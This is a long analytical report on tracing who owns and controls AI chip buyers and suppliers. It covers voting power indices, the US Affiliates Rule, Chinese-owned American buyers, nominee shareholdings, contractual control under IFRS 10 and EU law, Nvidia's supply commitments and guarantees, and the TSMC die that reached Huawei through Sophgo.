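To apply the index to the chain, the auditor has to know who owns the rest of B and C. Suppose one outsider owns the other half of B and a different outsider owns the other half of C. Neither half can outvote the other, so a decision in C needs the agreement of the listed company and both outsiders. The listed company can therefore block any decision in C but cannot force one through. The pivotal owner is the last to join, and each of the three comes last in two of the six possible orders, so the listed company's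 index is one third.

Now suppose instead that five outsiders hold 10% each of B and another five hold 10% each of C. The listed company needs only one ally in each company. It is pivotal unless it joins before all five outsiders in B or before all five in C, which gives an index of

1 − 1/6 − 1/6 + 1/11 = 25/33, or about 76%.

| Method | What it measures | Listed company's position in C |
|---|---|---|
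| Cascading 50% rule | An unbroken chain of stakes of at least half | Counts as owner |
| Multiplied stakes | Share of profits | 15% |
| Shapley-Shubik, one other owner at each of B and C | Share of voting power | 33% |
| Shapley-Shubik, five small owners at each of B and C | Share of voting power | 76% |

The cascade can also miss control that multiplication would pick up. Suppose a listed company owns all of firm A and 45% of firm B, and that A holds 40% of a chip buyer and B holds the other 60%. Multiplying the stakes gives the listed company 40% + 0.45 × 60% = 67% of the buyer's profits. Under a cascading rule, B's stake does not count because the listed company owns less than half of B, so the buyer appears to be only 40% owned by the listed company.

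Voting power can also have little to do with the number of shares held. If three shareholders hold 49%, 49% and 2%, any two of them have a majority together, but none has one alone. Whatever order they join a coalition in, the second to join is pivotal. Each shareholder comes second in two of the six possible orders, so all three have a voting power index of one third. An auditor who ignored stakes below 5% would overlook a shareholder with as much voting power as either of the large ones. If the 2% shareholder secretly takes instructions from one of the 49% shareholders, that larger shareholder controls 51% of the votes, and its index rises from one third to one.

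The index has well-known weaknesses. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) notes that ownership is an objective quantity but control can only be estimated, because companies can attach different voting rights to different shares and shareholders form blocs. It adds that power indices had not been widely accepted, for both computational and conceptual reasons. The index also treats every order in which shareholders could join a coalition as equally likely, which is unrealistic for a founder and his brother, who will nearly always vote together. For an auditor, the index is most useful for deciding which small shareholders to investigate.

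Researchers have found ways to keep the calculations manageable. *The Origin of Corporate Control Power* (2021) applied the index to companies on the Chinese stock market and counted only the ten largest shareholders of each. Counting nine or eleven barely changed the number of companies in which one shareholder had all the voting power. *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (2026) uses the Network Power Index, which extends the same idea to whole ownership networks. A simulation identifies the pivotal investor in each company, then passes that investor's control down to the companies below.

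Such studies tend to find that control is more concentrated than ownership. According to the summary in *How the network properties of shareholders vary with investor type and country* (2018), the best-known study, *The network of global corporate control* (2011), found a bow-tie structure in which control flows to a small, tightly connected group of financial institutions. An auditor can use this as background, but with care, because a large fund manager may have a high score in thousands of companies without telling any of them where to send its chips.

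### The Affiliates Rule

Until 29 September 2025, Entity List restrictions on a company covered its branches in the same country but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed those by name. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. It did the same for companies owned to the same extent by parties on the Military End-User List and by certain parties under Treasury sanctions.

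BIS adds together the stakes of different listed owners. In its own example, Company A owns 35% of Company C and Company B owns 15%. Both owners are on the Entity List, and their combined 50% stake exactly meets the threshold, so C is restricted too. If C owns 50% of Company D, D is also restricted, although multiplying the stakes would give the listed owners only 25% of D. When the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. C is therefore subject to A's presumption of denial rather than B's case-by-case review, and would be even if A had the smaller stake.

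ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* stresses that the rule's test is ownership, not control. A company on the Entity List could own 49% of a firm and run it with the help of a friendly shareholder with 2%, and the rule would not automatically cover that firm. BIS treats a significant minority stake or overlapping board membership as a red flag, so the exporter should look further before shipping. BIS can also add such a firm to the Entity List by name.

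When an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much, BIS's Red Flag 29 requires it to resolve the uncertainty, find a licence exception that applies, or apply for a licence. The application must describe the exporter's checks and explain why they failed. Liability is strict, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”*, so an exporter can break the rule without knowing about the listed owner, although BIS may take knowledge into account when it sets the penalty.

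BIS's main argument for the rule is that a listed company can set up new subsidiaries faster than officials can list them. Inspur's history supports this, since BIS did not list the six subsidiaries until two years after it listed the group. BIS also argued that exporters should already know how to check ownership, because the Treasury has long applied the same 50% test to its sanctions.

*New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025), a law firm article on Mondaq, estimates that the rule raised the number of restricted parties from just over 3,000 to tens of thousands. No official list names them all, and BIS conceded that the government's Consolidated Screening List would no longer be complete. Another law firm article on Mondaq says that once a customer crosses the threshold, the exporter must identify every shareholder on a restricted-party list, even those with tiny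 stakes, because one of them may bring stricter terms.

BIS expected only about 245 extra licence applications a year, but that figure excludes ownership searches that don't lead to an application. The objection is strongest for customers in countries with closed registers, where the rule makes exporters responsible for facts they may have no lawful way to discover. Without the rule, though, a listed company could keep buying through a new subsidiary until BIS noticed.

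The rule was in force for only six weeks, but its suspension is not evidence that it failed. The United States agreed to suspend it as part of a trade deal with China announced on 1 November 2025 (International Trade Insights, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, after which it would return automatically (Federal Register, 2025). Days before the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it until 10 January 2027 without giving a substantive reason (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the new date to the trade truce, under which China suspended its own restrictions on rare-earth exports.

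While the suspension lasts, a foreign subsidiary again escapes its parent's Entity List restrictions unless BIS lists the subsidiary itself. Crowell & Moring tells exporters that their duty under Red Flag 29 continues during the suspension. This seems mistaken, because the suspension covers the part of the regulations where BIS added the red flag. An exporter would still be unwise to ignore a listed shareholder, because other controls may apply to the shipment.

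A separate BIS rule of November 2026, on remote access to AI chips, applies to customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or certain other countries. It sets no percentage threshold for ownership. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must also keep records of whether a data centre's customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from those countries. This approach is closer to what an investigator wants to know, but it leaves more room for argument about who the ultimate parent is.

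### Two Californian buyers with Chinese owners

In November 2026 CBS News published an investigation of two American companies that buy Nvidia's most advanced chips and have Chinese owners. C4ADS, a Washington research group that uses public records to uncover smuggling and sanctions violations, examined corporate filings and other ownership data at CBS's request.

The first is RiCloud AI of San Jose, whose parent, Yuxing, is listed in Hong Kong. RiCloud AI became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, ten weeks after it was incorporated, and is now a "preferred" partner with priority access to advanced chips. CBS News also reports that Yuxing's chief executive, Cong Yu, has a degree from a Chinese military college. Yuxing's chairman, Li Qiang, used to chair the data-centre company Global Switch, which Australia's defence department dropped as a provider in 2024 over national security concerns.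 These biographies are much weaker evidence than the shareholding. They are reasons to investigate further, but they do not show that anyone directs RiCloud AI on the Chinese military's behalf.

CBS News reports a $120 million deal in which RiCloud AI would lease 300 Nvidia B300 servers to Agencia, a whisky importer with a net income of $609,000 in 2025. After Li became its chairman, Agencia committed between $488 million and $598 million to data-centre deals. Li also chairs RiCloud AI, which may explain how a company as small as Agencia came to plan such large deals. But UKNIP's *Nvidia chip sales to Chinese-owned firms under scrutiny* notes that a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission described the $120 million agreement as a non-binding letter of intent, with a deposit that could be refundable.

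The US government has not accused RiCloud AI or Yuxing of wrongdoing. Agencia did not respond to CBS News. It had announced in February that its move into data centres was part of a review of opportunities outside whisky. Nvidia did not answer questions about its background checks on RiCloud AI.

The second company, Aivres, does far more business. It exported at least $5.6 billion of technology from the United States to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records that The New York Times analysed with the data firm ImportGenius. This included more than $3 billion of computers and equipment with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Megaspeed was among the recipients of the exports. Aivres is an "elite" Nvidia partner, the highest tier. It is not on the Entity List, and IBTimes UK notes that the records do not establish any illegal transfer of chips to China. Federal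 officials have begun looking into its business, but The New York Times could not establish how far they had got. Aivres and Inspur did not respond to the newspaper. An Nvidia spokesman said the company does not support "diverted products" and sells to well-known partners who work with it to comply with export rules.

CBS News calls Inspur the parent of Aivres, but Inspur owns one third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up*, which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation. A cascading 50% rule would not cover Aivres through that stake unless other listed companies held enough of the parent to bring the total to 50%.

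A third of the shares can still be enough for control. If many small investors hold the other two thirds, the largest shareholder is pivotal whenever between a quarter and three quarters of their votes have already joined a coalition. The Shapley-Shubik index therefore gives it half of the voting power. In practice it may have more, since one third of the shares is a majority at any meeting where fewer than two thirds of the shares vote. An auditor judging Inspur's real influence would look at attendance at shareholders' meetings and who nominates the directors.

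Even a larger stake would not bring Aivres under the Affiliates Rule. Holland & Knight's *BIS Expands Impact Of U.S. Export Controls With 50 Percent Rule* (2025) describes the rule as applying to foreign entities, and Aivres is American. Nvidia's sales to a buyer in California are also not normally exports, so the controls apply mainly when the buyer sends the servers abroad. UKNIP reports that Senators John Curtis and Lisa Blunt Rochester have urged the Commerce Department to tighten the rules on sales to American subsidiaries of Chinese-owned firms.

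Nvidia's accounts show how much the method of assigning customers to countries matters. The company used to divide its sales by the customer's billing location. In November 2025 it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters. The switch attributed an extra $7.9 billion of its 2024 billings to Chinese companies, without any change in where the chips were. Nvidia cautions that a customer's headquarters, the end user and the shipping destination may all be in different places.

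### Small stakes, nominees and closed registers

A company that knows the ownership threshold can stay below it. A listed company with 51% of a subsidiary can sell 2% to a business partner and keep running it much as before. Auditors should therefore look at when a stake changed as well as how large it is, because a sale shortly before or after a new rule deserves an explanation. BIS asked for comments on whether 50% was too high. A lower threshold would catch more of these arrangements but also cover many companies in which a listed firm is only a passive investor.

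*Nominees*, who hold shares or directorships for someone else, are harder to deal with because the arrangement is often a private agreement that appears in no register. Suppose a listed company owns 40% of a server firm openly and another 10% through its lawyer. The firm meets the 50% threshold, but an exporter who searches every public record correctly will find only 40%. Typical warning signs are a shareholder with no apparent means to pay for the shares, or a director who sits on the boards of hundreds of unrelated companies. Proof usually requires the private agreement or bank records showing who paid for the shares and who receives the dividends. Bank records may also reveal a lender or customer with more influence than any shareholder.

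Beneficial-ownership registers are meant to solve this problem by recording the people who own or control a company, but the United States has largely abandoned its own. On 11 August 2026, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued a final rule that permanently exempts American companies from reporting their beneficial owners. FinCEN will also delete what US persons have already reported. Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they need not name their American owners.

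When FinCEN first made this change on an interim basis in March 2025, it estimated that about 20,000 entities would still have to report, down from an original 32 million, according to Mayer Brown's *End Of The Road* (2025). RiCloud AI and Aivres are American companies, so they have no duty to tell FinCEN who owns them, whatever their shareholders' nationality.

FinCEN's reasons, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule* (2026), were privacy, the burden on businesses and the possibility of getting the information in other ways. The last reason is partly valid for investigators with legal powers, because a separate FinCEN rule on customer due diligence still applies to banks. That rule does not help journalists or exporters, but neither did the register, which was never open to the public. National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* (2026) notes that the law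 behind the register still stands, so a later administration could restore the duty to report.

The European Union has kept its registers but restricted who can search them. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that had opened them to the general public, because it interfered too much with privacy. A 2024 directive restored access for people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering, and gave member states until 10 July 2026 to put this into national law. An investigator who wants to know who owns a chip buyer may have to show a connection with financial crime before seeing the entry.

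Even an accessible register can be wrong, because its information comes mainly from the companies, and a company that uses a nominee will probably report the nominee. Registers can also miss owners who fall below their thresholds. FinCEN defines a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25% of it. If five cousins each own 20%, none of them meets the ownership test, and the family appears in the register only if the company reports that one of them exercises substantial control.

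## Control through loans, contracts and reserved capacity

An ownership graph leaves out customers, lenders and guarantors, who can decide where AI chips go without holding shares in any of the companies involved. Evidence of such control is in annual reports, registers of secured loans and the contracts, but most of the contracts are confidential.

### What a contract can control

A customer that reserves factory capacity may sign a *take-or-pay* contract, which requires payment for the output even if the customer doesn't collect it. The customer may also pay in advance, which helps the supplier build new production lines. Suppose a packaging plant can process 10,000 wafers a month and one customer has reserved 7,000. Other customers must compete for the remaining 3,000, or get nothing if the supply contract is exclusive, even though the plant's owner hasn't changed.

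Nvidia reserves capacity at several stages of production. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* reports agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor. Kinsus, which makes the small boards (substrates) that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the server, is also due to increase the capacity it sets aside for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its previous level.

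A loan may be secured by the chips alone or by the borrower's whole business. Its conditions, called *covenants*, often forbid the borrower to sell the chips, move them or take on more debt without the lender's consent. As long as the borrower keeps to the terms, the lender can block certain decisions but does not run the business.

A guarantor promises to pay if somebody else does not. A young AI company may be unable to lease a large data centre because the landlord's bank doubts that the company will survive for 20 years. If a richer company guarantees the rent, the bank will lend to the landlord. The guarantor can ask for something in return, such as a say over which chips go into the building.

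Special-purpose companies often combine these arrangements. Investors set up a new company, which borrows money, buys chips and leases them to one tenant. If the tenant stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips and the lease but usually not on the investors' other property. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that xAI was arranging $20 billion of such financing. The special-purpose company would buy Nvidia processors and rent them to xAI for five years, and Nvidia would invest up to $2 billion.

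An investor or lender can also negotiate a board seat, a right to attend board meetings, or a veto over the budget. A budget veto matters much more than a veto over winding up the company, because the board must approve a budget every year.

### Two legal tests that look past shares

International Financial Reporting Standard 10 (IFRS 10), which companies in many countries follow, determines when one company must include another in its accounts. An investor controls a company if it meets three conditions:

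- it has power over the company, meaning existing rights to direct the activities that significantly affect the company's returns
- it has exposure, or rights, to variable returns from its involvement with the company
- it can use its power to affect the amount of those returns

In a hypothetical case, a firm called Harrow lends a company called Quay $400 million to buy 10,000 AI chips. Harrow also buys all of Quay's computing output for five years at a fixed $2 per chip-hour. An ownership search would show Harrow with a 0% stake, because Quay's only shareholder is a local businessman who invested $1,000.

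Harrow easily meets the condition on variable returns. If Quay failed after a year, still owing $330 million, and the chips sold for $280 million, Harrow would lose $50 million and the businessman at most his $1,000. Harrow would gain if the market price rose to $3 per chip-hour, saving $87.6 million a year on the 87.6 million chip-hours the chips provide. IFRS 10 also counts less direct benefits as returns, including access to scarce products.

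Power is harder to establish. Suppose that Quay's director decides how to maintain the chips, when to replace them and when to sell them, and that Harrow can intervene only after a default. IFRS 10 calls a right like Harrow's *protective* and does not treat it as power. It also says that economic dependence alone, such as a supplier's reliance on its main customer, does not give the customer power. Harrow decides what runs on the chips, but this has little effect on Quay's returns because the price is fixed. Harrow probably would not control Quay, though an accountant would also ask whether Harrow had designed the company and kept other rights over it.

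Suppose Harrow can also approve Quay's budget, replace its manager and decide when to sell the chips. These rights let Harrow direct the activities that determine Quay's returns, and it would use them for its own benefit rather than as someone else's agent. Harrow therefore meets all three conditions and must include Quay in its accounts.

Under the EU Merger Regulation, one party controls another if rights, contracts or any other means give it the possibility of exercising *decisive influence*, even if it has never used that influence. The European Commission's guidance is that long-term supply agreements or credit from a customer can confer control in exceptional cases, when combined with structural links. To confer control by itself, a contract must give a party power over the other's management and resources similar to a shareholder's, and it must last a very long time.

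Harrow's loan and purchase contract create dependence, but without structural links they probably do not amount to control. The power to approve the budget and replace the manager is much stronger evidence of control, because the guidance treats the budget, the business plan and senior appointments as strategic decisions, although five years might still be too short to establish it.

| Question | Loan and output contract only | With rights over budget, manager and chip sales |
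|---|---|---|
| Harrow's shares in Quay | 0% | 0% |
| Control under IFRS 10? | Probably not | Yes |
| Decisive influence under EU law? | Probably not | Probably, if the rights last long enough |
| Does Harrow decide who uses the chips? | Yes | Yes |

The legal tests concern control of a company, but an investigator tracing chips needs to know who controls their use. Harrow could let an undisclosed client use all 10,000 chips without meeting either test.

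American accounting rules apply a test similar to the one in IFRS 10 to *variable interest entities*, companies that others may control by means other than votes. In its report for the quarter ending 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) disclosed $3.3 billion of investments in firms that finance AI infrastructure. It could lose up to $4.7 billion on those that were variable interest entities. Nvidia judged that it was not their *primary beneficiary*, the party that must include them in its accounts. Outsiders cannot read the contracts on which it based this judgment.

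### The partnerships that the FTC examined

The best official account of contractual influence in AI is a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The FTC had ordered the companies to hand over information on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. Together the three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion.

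The FTC's staff found that the cloud companies had obtained large equity stakes in the AI developers and rights to a share of their revenue. They also had varying rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions and to exclude competitors. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services, which returned that money to the investor as sales. Some partners also shared intellectual property and confidential performance and financial information.

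The staff identified a risk that the partnerships could restrict other companies' access to computing power and engineers, make it costly for developers to change cloud provider, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lacked. The report did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. The FTC cannot legally publish confidential commercial information from such studies, so readers learn what kinds of rights exist but often not who holds them.

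Competition authorities have been reluctant to treat Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could not investigate the partnership under merger law. UK law recognises a lower level of control called *material influence*, which the CMA believed Microsoft had held since 2019. The CMA found that this influence had not grown into actual control of OpenAI's commercial policy, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for computing power. It said its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

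Rights like these can change quickly. In January 2025 Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing became a right of first refusal. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. An auditor who relied on the original partnership terms would report an exclusive right that Microsoft no longer has.

### Reading Nvidia's supply commitments

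Companies listed in the United States report large purchase commitments in the notes to their accounts. Nvidia's notes are good for learning the method because its commitments have grown quickly and it reports them every quarter.

The first step is to list the commitment totals by date and compare them with sales. Fortune (2026) gives the totals for October 2025 and January 2026, Nvidia's July report gives those for April and July, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* gives the figure for October 2026.

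| Quarter ended | Supply commitments ($bn) | Revenue in the quarter ($bn) | Commitments divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50.3 | 57.0 | 0.9 |
| January 2026 | 95.2 | 68.1 | 1.4 |
| April 2026 | 119 | 81.6 | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | 279 | 96.2 | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | 390 | 115.8 | 3.4 |

Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, but its commitments increased almost eightfold. Cost of sales is a better comparison than revenue, because the commitments are for things Nvidia buys. Based on the gross margins Nvidia reported for the two October quarters, the commitments rose from about 3 quarters' worth of cost of sales to about 13.

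The second step is to find out when the commitments fall due. In July Nvidia had committed $87 billion for fiscal 2028, which is roughly calendar 2027. By October this had risen to $203 billion. Its commitments for fiscal 2028 and later rose by $134 billion, more than the $111 billion rise in total commitments, because the amount due in the current year fell as the year went by. An auditor who looked only at the totals would underestimate how much future supply Nvidia had secured in those three months.

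The auditor then checks the description for the type of input and how binding the obligation is. Nvidia described its July commitments as mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities, and attributed the October increase mostly to buying memory several years ahead. It can cancel, reschedule or adjust some agreements before it places firm orders, so the $390 billion is not all take-or-pay. But the commitments still bind Nvidia to some extent. After the US government restricted sales of its H20 chip to China in 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchases it could no longer use.

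Prepayments are much smaller. *Wiki/Primary documents*, an anonymous summary of Nvidia's filings, puts prepaid supply and capacity agreements at $3.5 billion in October 2025, about 7% of the commitments at the time. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, has since indicated that the company could use prepayments or other finance to help suppliers expand.

Advance payments also appear in the seller's accounts. In July 2026, Nvidia owed customers products or services for which they had already paid $2.8 billion, up from $160 million in January. One or more customers had therefore begun paying much more before delivery, perhaps to secure a place in the queue, but the accounts do not identify them.

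### Customers, leases and guarantees

American accounting rules require a company to disclose when a customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but not to name the customer. Three direct customers provided 14%, 11% and 11% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia*. Together, these unnamed companies spent about $42 billion. Some may be server makers, so they are not necessarily the three largest users of Nvidia's chips.

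Very large buyers can fall below the threshold. Ten per cent of Nvidia's revenue for the October quarter is $11.6 billion, so a company could have bought $11 billion of chips in those three months without appearing in the disclosure. A buyer that divided its orders between two server makers would be even harder to notice. Companies under common control count as one customer, but only if the seller knows about the connection.

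Smaller suppliers' accounts often contain more detail. CoreWeave reported in its March 2025 prospectus that Microsoft accounted for 62% of its 2024 revenue. A customer that large has influence over a supplier's plans even without voting rights, although under IFRS 10 the supplier's dependence alone would not amount to control.

A large unpaid balance can also mean that the seller is financing a customer's purchases. Nvidia sometimes gives financially strong customers up to a year to pay. In July 2026, five direct customers owed 70% of the $63 billion it was waiting to collect, and one of them owed 22% of the total, or about $14 billion.

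Lease notes in a company's accounts can identify buildings that it has rented for another company. Nvidia had signed $20 billion of leases, with terms of about fifteen years, for data centres that it expected to pass on to third parties. A property record could name Nvidia as the tenant of one of these data centres even though a different company will occupy it. Another $25 billion of future leases were mainly for Nvidia's own engineering and testing.

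Nvidia also supports smaller cloud companies, known as *neoclouds*. According to Fortune (2026), it guarantees payment for a minimum share of a data centre's capacity, which satisfies the banks, and takes a cut of rental income above that level. Suppose the guaranteed minimum is $300 million a year. If other customers pay the neocloud $200 million, Nvidia pays the remaining $100 million. If they pay $450 million, Nvidia receives a cut of the extra $150 million.

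Nvidia had about $36 billion of these commitments in July and $32 billion in October. A neocloud can withdraw the capacity from Nvidia and sell it to others at a better price. On these terms, Nvidia has a strong financial interest in the data centre but does not choose its tenants, though undisclosed conditions could change that assessment.

The guarantee for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, gives Nvidia more control. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to cover up to $105 billion of rent and power payments if OpenAI defaults on leases there. The landlord, SB Energy, plans nine buildings with about 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity, and each lease runs for 20 years. In return, the site will house only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions, even though Nvidia will be neither landlord nor tenant.

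Each guarantee starts only when its building is ready, the first in fiscal 2029, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. The guarantees also end if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia has not yet had to pay anything under its guarantees, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). By October its maximum exposure under all guarantees was $118 billion, about $9.5 billion more than the total it reported in August.

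These numbers are easy to add up wrongly. Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's total commitments at $540 billion, made up of $390 billion for supply, $118 billion in guarantees and $32 billion for neoclouds. Hardwareluxx reports Nvidia's own total as $518 billion, including $102 billion for cloud services and data-centre leases. Neither total measures control, because Nvidia may never have to pay out on a guarantee, and a veto right that cost little may not appear in the accounts at all.

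### Searching registers of secured loans

In the United States, a lender with a claim on a borrower's equipment normally files a *financing statement* with a state office. The statement names the borrower and the secured party and describes the collateral, which may be a list of servers or "all assets". Later filings record changes, transfers to a new lender and the end of the claim. To find these filings, an investigator has to search under the borrower's exact legal name in the state where it is incorporated, not the state where the chips are.

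The auditor searches for financing statements filed against every company in the group, including any special-purpose company, then compares the filing dates with chip deliveries and new leases. A statement covering all assets and filed a week before a large delivery suggests that the lender paid for the chips, but doesn't prove it, because lenders can file before they lend and the statement usually omits the amount, the interest rate and the covenants. The secured party may also be a bank acting as agent for unnamed lenders.

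British records are more useful. A lender normally has to register its claim at Companies House within 21 days, and the public can read the document that created it. That document often forbids the borrower to grant other claims or sell assets without the lender's consent. The separate loan agreement, which may contain the most important vetoes, can still be private.

### OpenAI's agreements for memory

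On 1 October 2025 OpenAI announced partnerships with Samsung and SK Hynix as part of Stargate, its programme to build data centres. According to OpenAI, the two companies planned to expand production of advanced memory, with a target of 900,000 wafers a month. SK described this as more than twice the world's capacity for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the time, but the target was for DRAM, the broader type of memory that includes HBM.

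The companies had signed letters of intent, which normally record a plan and leave the binding terms for a later contract. The announcement gave no price, delivery schedule or minimum purchase. Press reports estimated that 900,000 wafers would be as much as 40% of world DRAM production, and some commentators wrote as if OpenAI had already bought them, which the published terms did not support.

Memory prices rose sharply in the following months. A letter of intent can influence a market without reserving any output, and the announcement may have contributed to the increase by encouraging other buyers to order early. But demand for AI servers was already growing quickly, so the timing alone does not show how much effect the announcement had.

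To find out whether the plan became an order, an auditor would look for customer advances in the memory makers' accounts, new long-term contracts, and production lines assigned to OpenAI. OpenAI was a private company at the time and did not publish a table of commitments like Nvidia's. Nvidia's memory purchases are much better documented because they are included in a figure it has to report.

### Ordinary purchasing or foreclosure

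Most of these contracts have good commercial reasons. Suppliers are more willing to build a factory if someone has promised to buy its output, and banks lend more readily when a stronger company shares the risk. SiliconANGLE advises even ordinary business customers to seek multi-year allocations, because assured supply is worth more than a small discount during a shortage. Nvidia says that many AI companies have plenty of demand but cannot get long-term infrastructure contracts or cheap finance on their own.

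The competition concern is *foreclosure*, shutting rivals out of an input or a group of customers. One way to assess it is to compare what a buyer has reserved with what it needs. Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $424 billion if it meets its forecast for the last quarter. It expects revenue to grow 75% in fiscal 2028 with a gross margin of 72% to 73%, which implies sales of about $741 billion and costs of $200 billion to $208 billion. Its supply commitments for that year are $203 billion, within the range of what it would need.

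That is evidence against hoarding, though the comparison is rough. Cost of sales includes more than purchased parts, and Nvidia buys parts months before it sells the finished chips. Nvidia also raised the forecast partly because it expected to secure manufacturing capacity, so the forecast depends partly on the reservations. Even a buyer that uses everything it reserves can leave too little for a smaller rival. That risk depends largely on whether the contracts pay for new production lines or take existing ones from other customers.

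The exclusivity clause in Ohio is a stronger reason for concern, since it keeps rival chips out of most of the site even if OpenAI would prefer them. Daniel Newman, an analyst quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But 'Disciplined'*, sees Nvidia's support for neoclouds as a way to build up large customers that will not turn to custom chips. He meant this as praise, but a competition authority might view the strategy less favourably. Nvidia can reply that it earns its return on a guarantee by selling chips, and that without the guarantee there might be no data centre for anyone's chips. That defence is reasonable as long as rivals can find other sites and lenders.

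Outsiders can rarely settle such questions, because the decisive terms are confidential. Nvidia's accounts do not divide the $390 billion by supplier, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of SK Hynix's memory or TSMC's packaging it has reserved. The accounts also do not show whether Nvidia may resell unused capacity or has priority when a factory falls behind. US securities rules require public companies to file important contracts but let them redact details that are immaterial and that they treat as confidential, while private companies may not have to file any.

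An investigator without legal powers can sometimes recover part of a hidden contract by comparing both parties' accounts. If a substrate maker reports $800 million of new customer advances in the same quarter that a chip designer reports $800 million of new prepayments, the two entries may record the same deal. A regulator who obtains the contract itself should begin with the clauses on priority, exclusivity, consent and default.

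## Finding who stands behind a fabrication order or a factory

A fabrication contract names the company that placed the order, but that company may be buying for someone else. The foundry is well placed to notice because it receives the design and makes every chip. But TSMC made an estimated two to three million dies (pieces of silicon that each become one chip) for a Chinese design company, and they apparently went to Huawei, which US rules had barred from using TSMC's factories since 2020. Similarly, a factory's registered owners may be acting for a company that cannot buy chipmaking machines itself.

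### What the foundry sees

A chip designer sends the foundry a design file, which describes the shapes to print on each layer of the chip. The foundry therefore knows the die's area and the process it needs. It also knows how many wafers the customer wants, who pays for them and where to ship them. It can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the process's transistor density. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 400 square millimetres has about 36 billion.

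These facts don't reliably reveal what the chip is for. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and even a foundry that can read it may struggle to judge the chip's performance. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may never learn what else goes into the package. The foundry's customer could join two of the 36-billion-transistor dies and add high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make an AI processor with 72 billion transistors.

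From 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product that combined HBM with more than 50 billion transistors. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the controlled level of performance, so a customer could order a die below the limit.

A front company will pass an Entity List check, so it is more useful to ask whether the order fits the buyer's business. If a designer with annual sales of $40 million orders $300 million of wafers, the foundry can ask who is paying and who will buy the chips, without opening the design file.

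### Sophgo's order and Huawei's processor

TSMC openly made AI dies for Huawei from 2019 until September 2020, according to *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* (Tom's Hardware). Four years later TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronic products apart and sells its findings, found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's most advanced AI processors. TechInsights' report was not public, but people familiar with it described the finding to the press (Bloomberg, *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC*, 22 October 2024).

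The die matched one that TSMC had made for Xiamen Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on the Entity List. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, Clarke reported in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. That October, TSMC also told Washington and Taipei that a restricted party might have received a chip TSMC had made for a customer, according to the Taipei Times (2025) account of the company's annual report.

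Sophgo did not look like a front. It sold AI chips for jobs such as video analysis, and its reported co-founder, Micree Zhan, ran Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* called any involvement with Huawei surprising, because Bitmain depended on TSMC and had a lot to lose. That was reasonable, but a foundry relying on this argument would have missed the problem.

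Sophgo denied ever having a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. According to TechSpot, Reuters' sources alleged that Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC. Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect. Huawei's statement could be literally true even if the allegation is correct, because Sophgo placed the order.

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending chips of 7 nanometres or finer to China if they could be used for AI, according to Claims Journal (2025). The department put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

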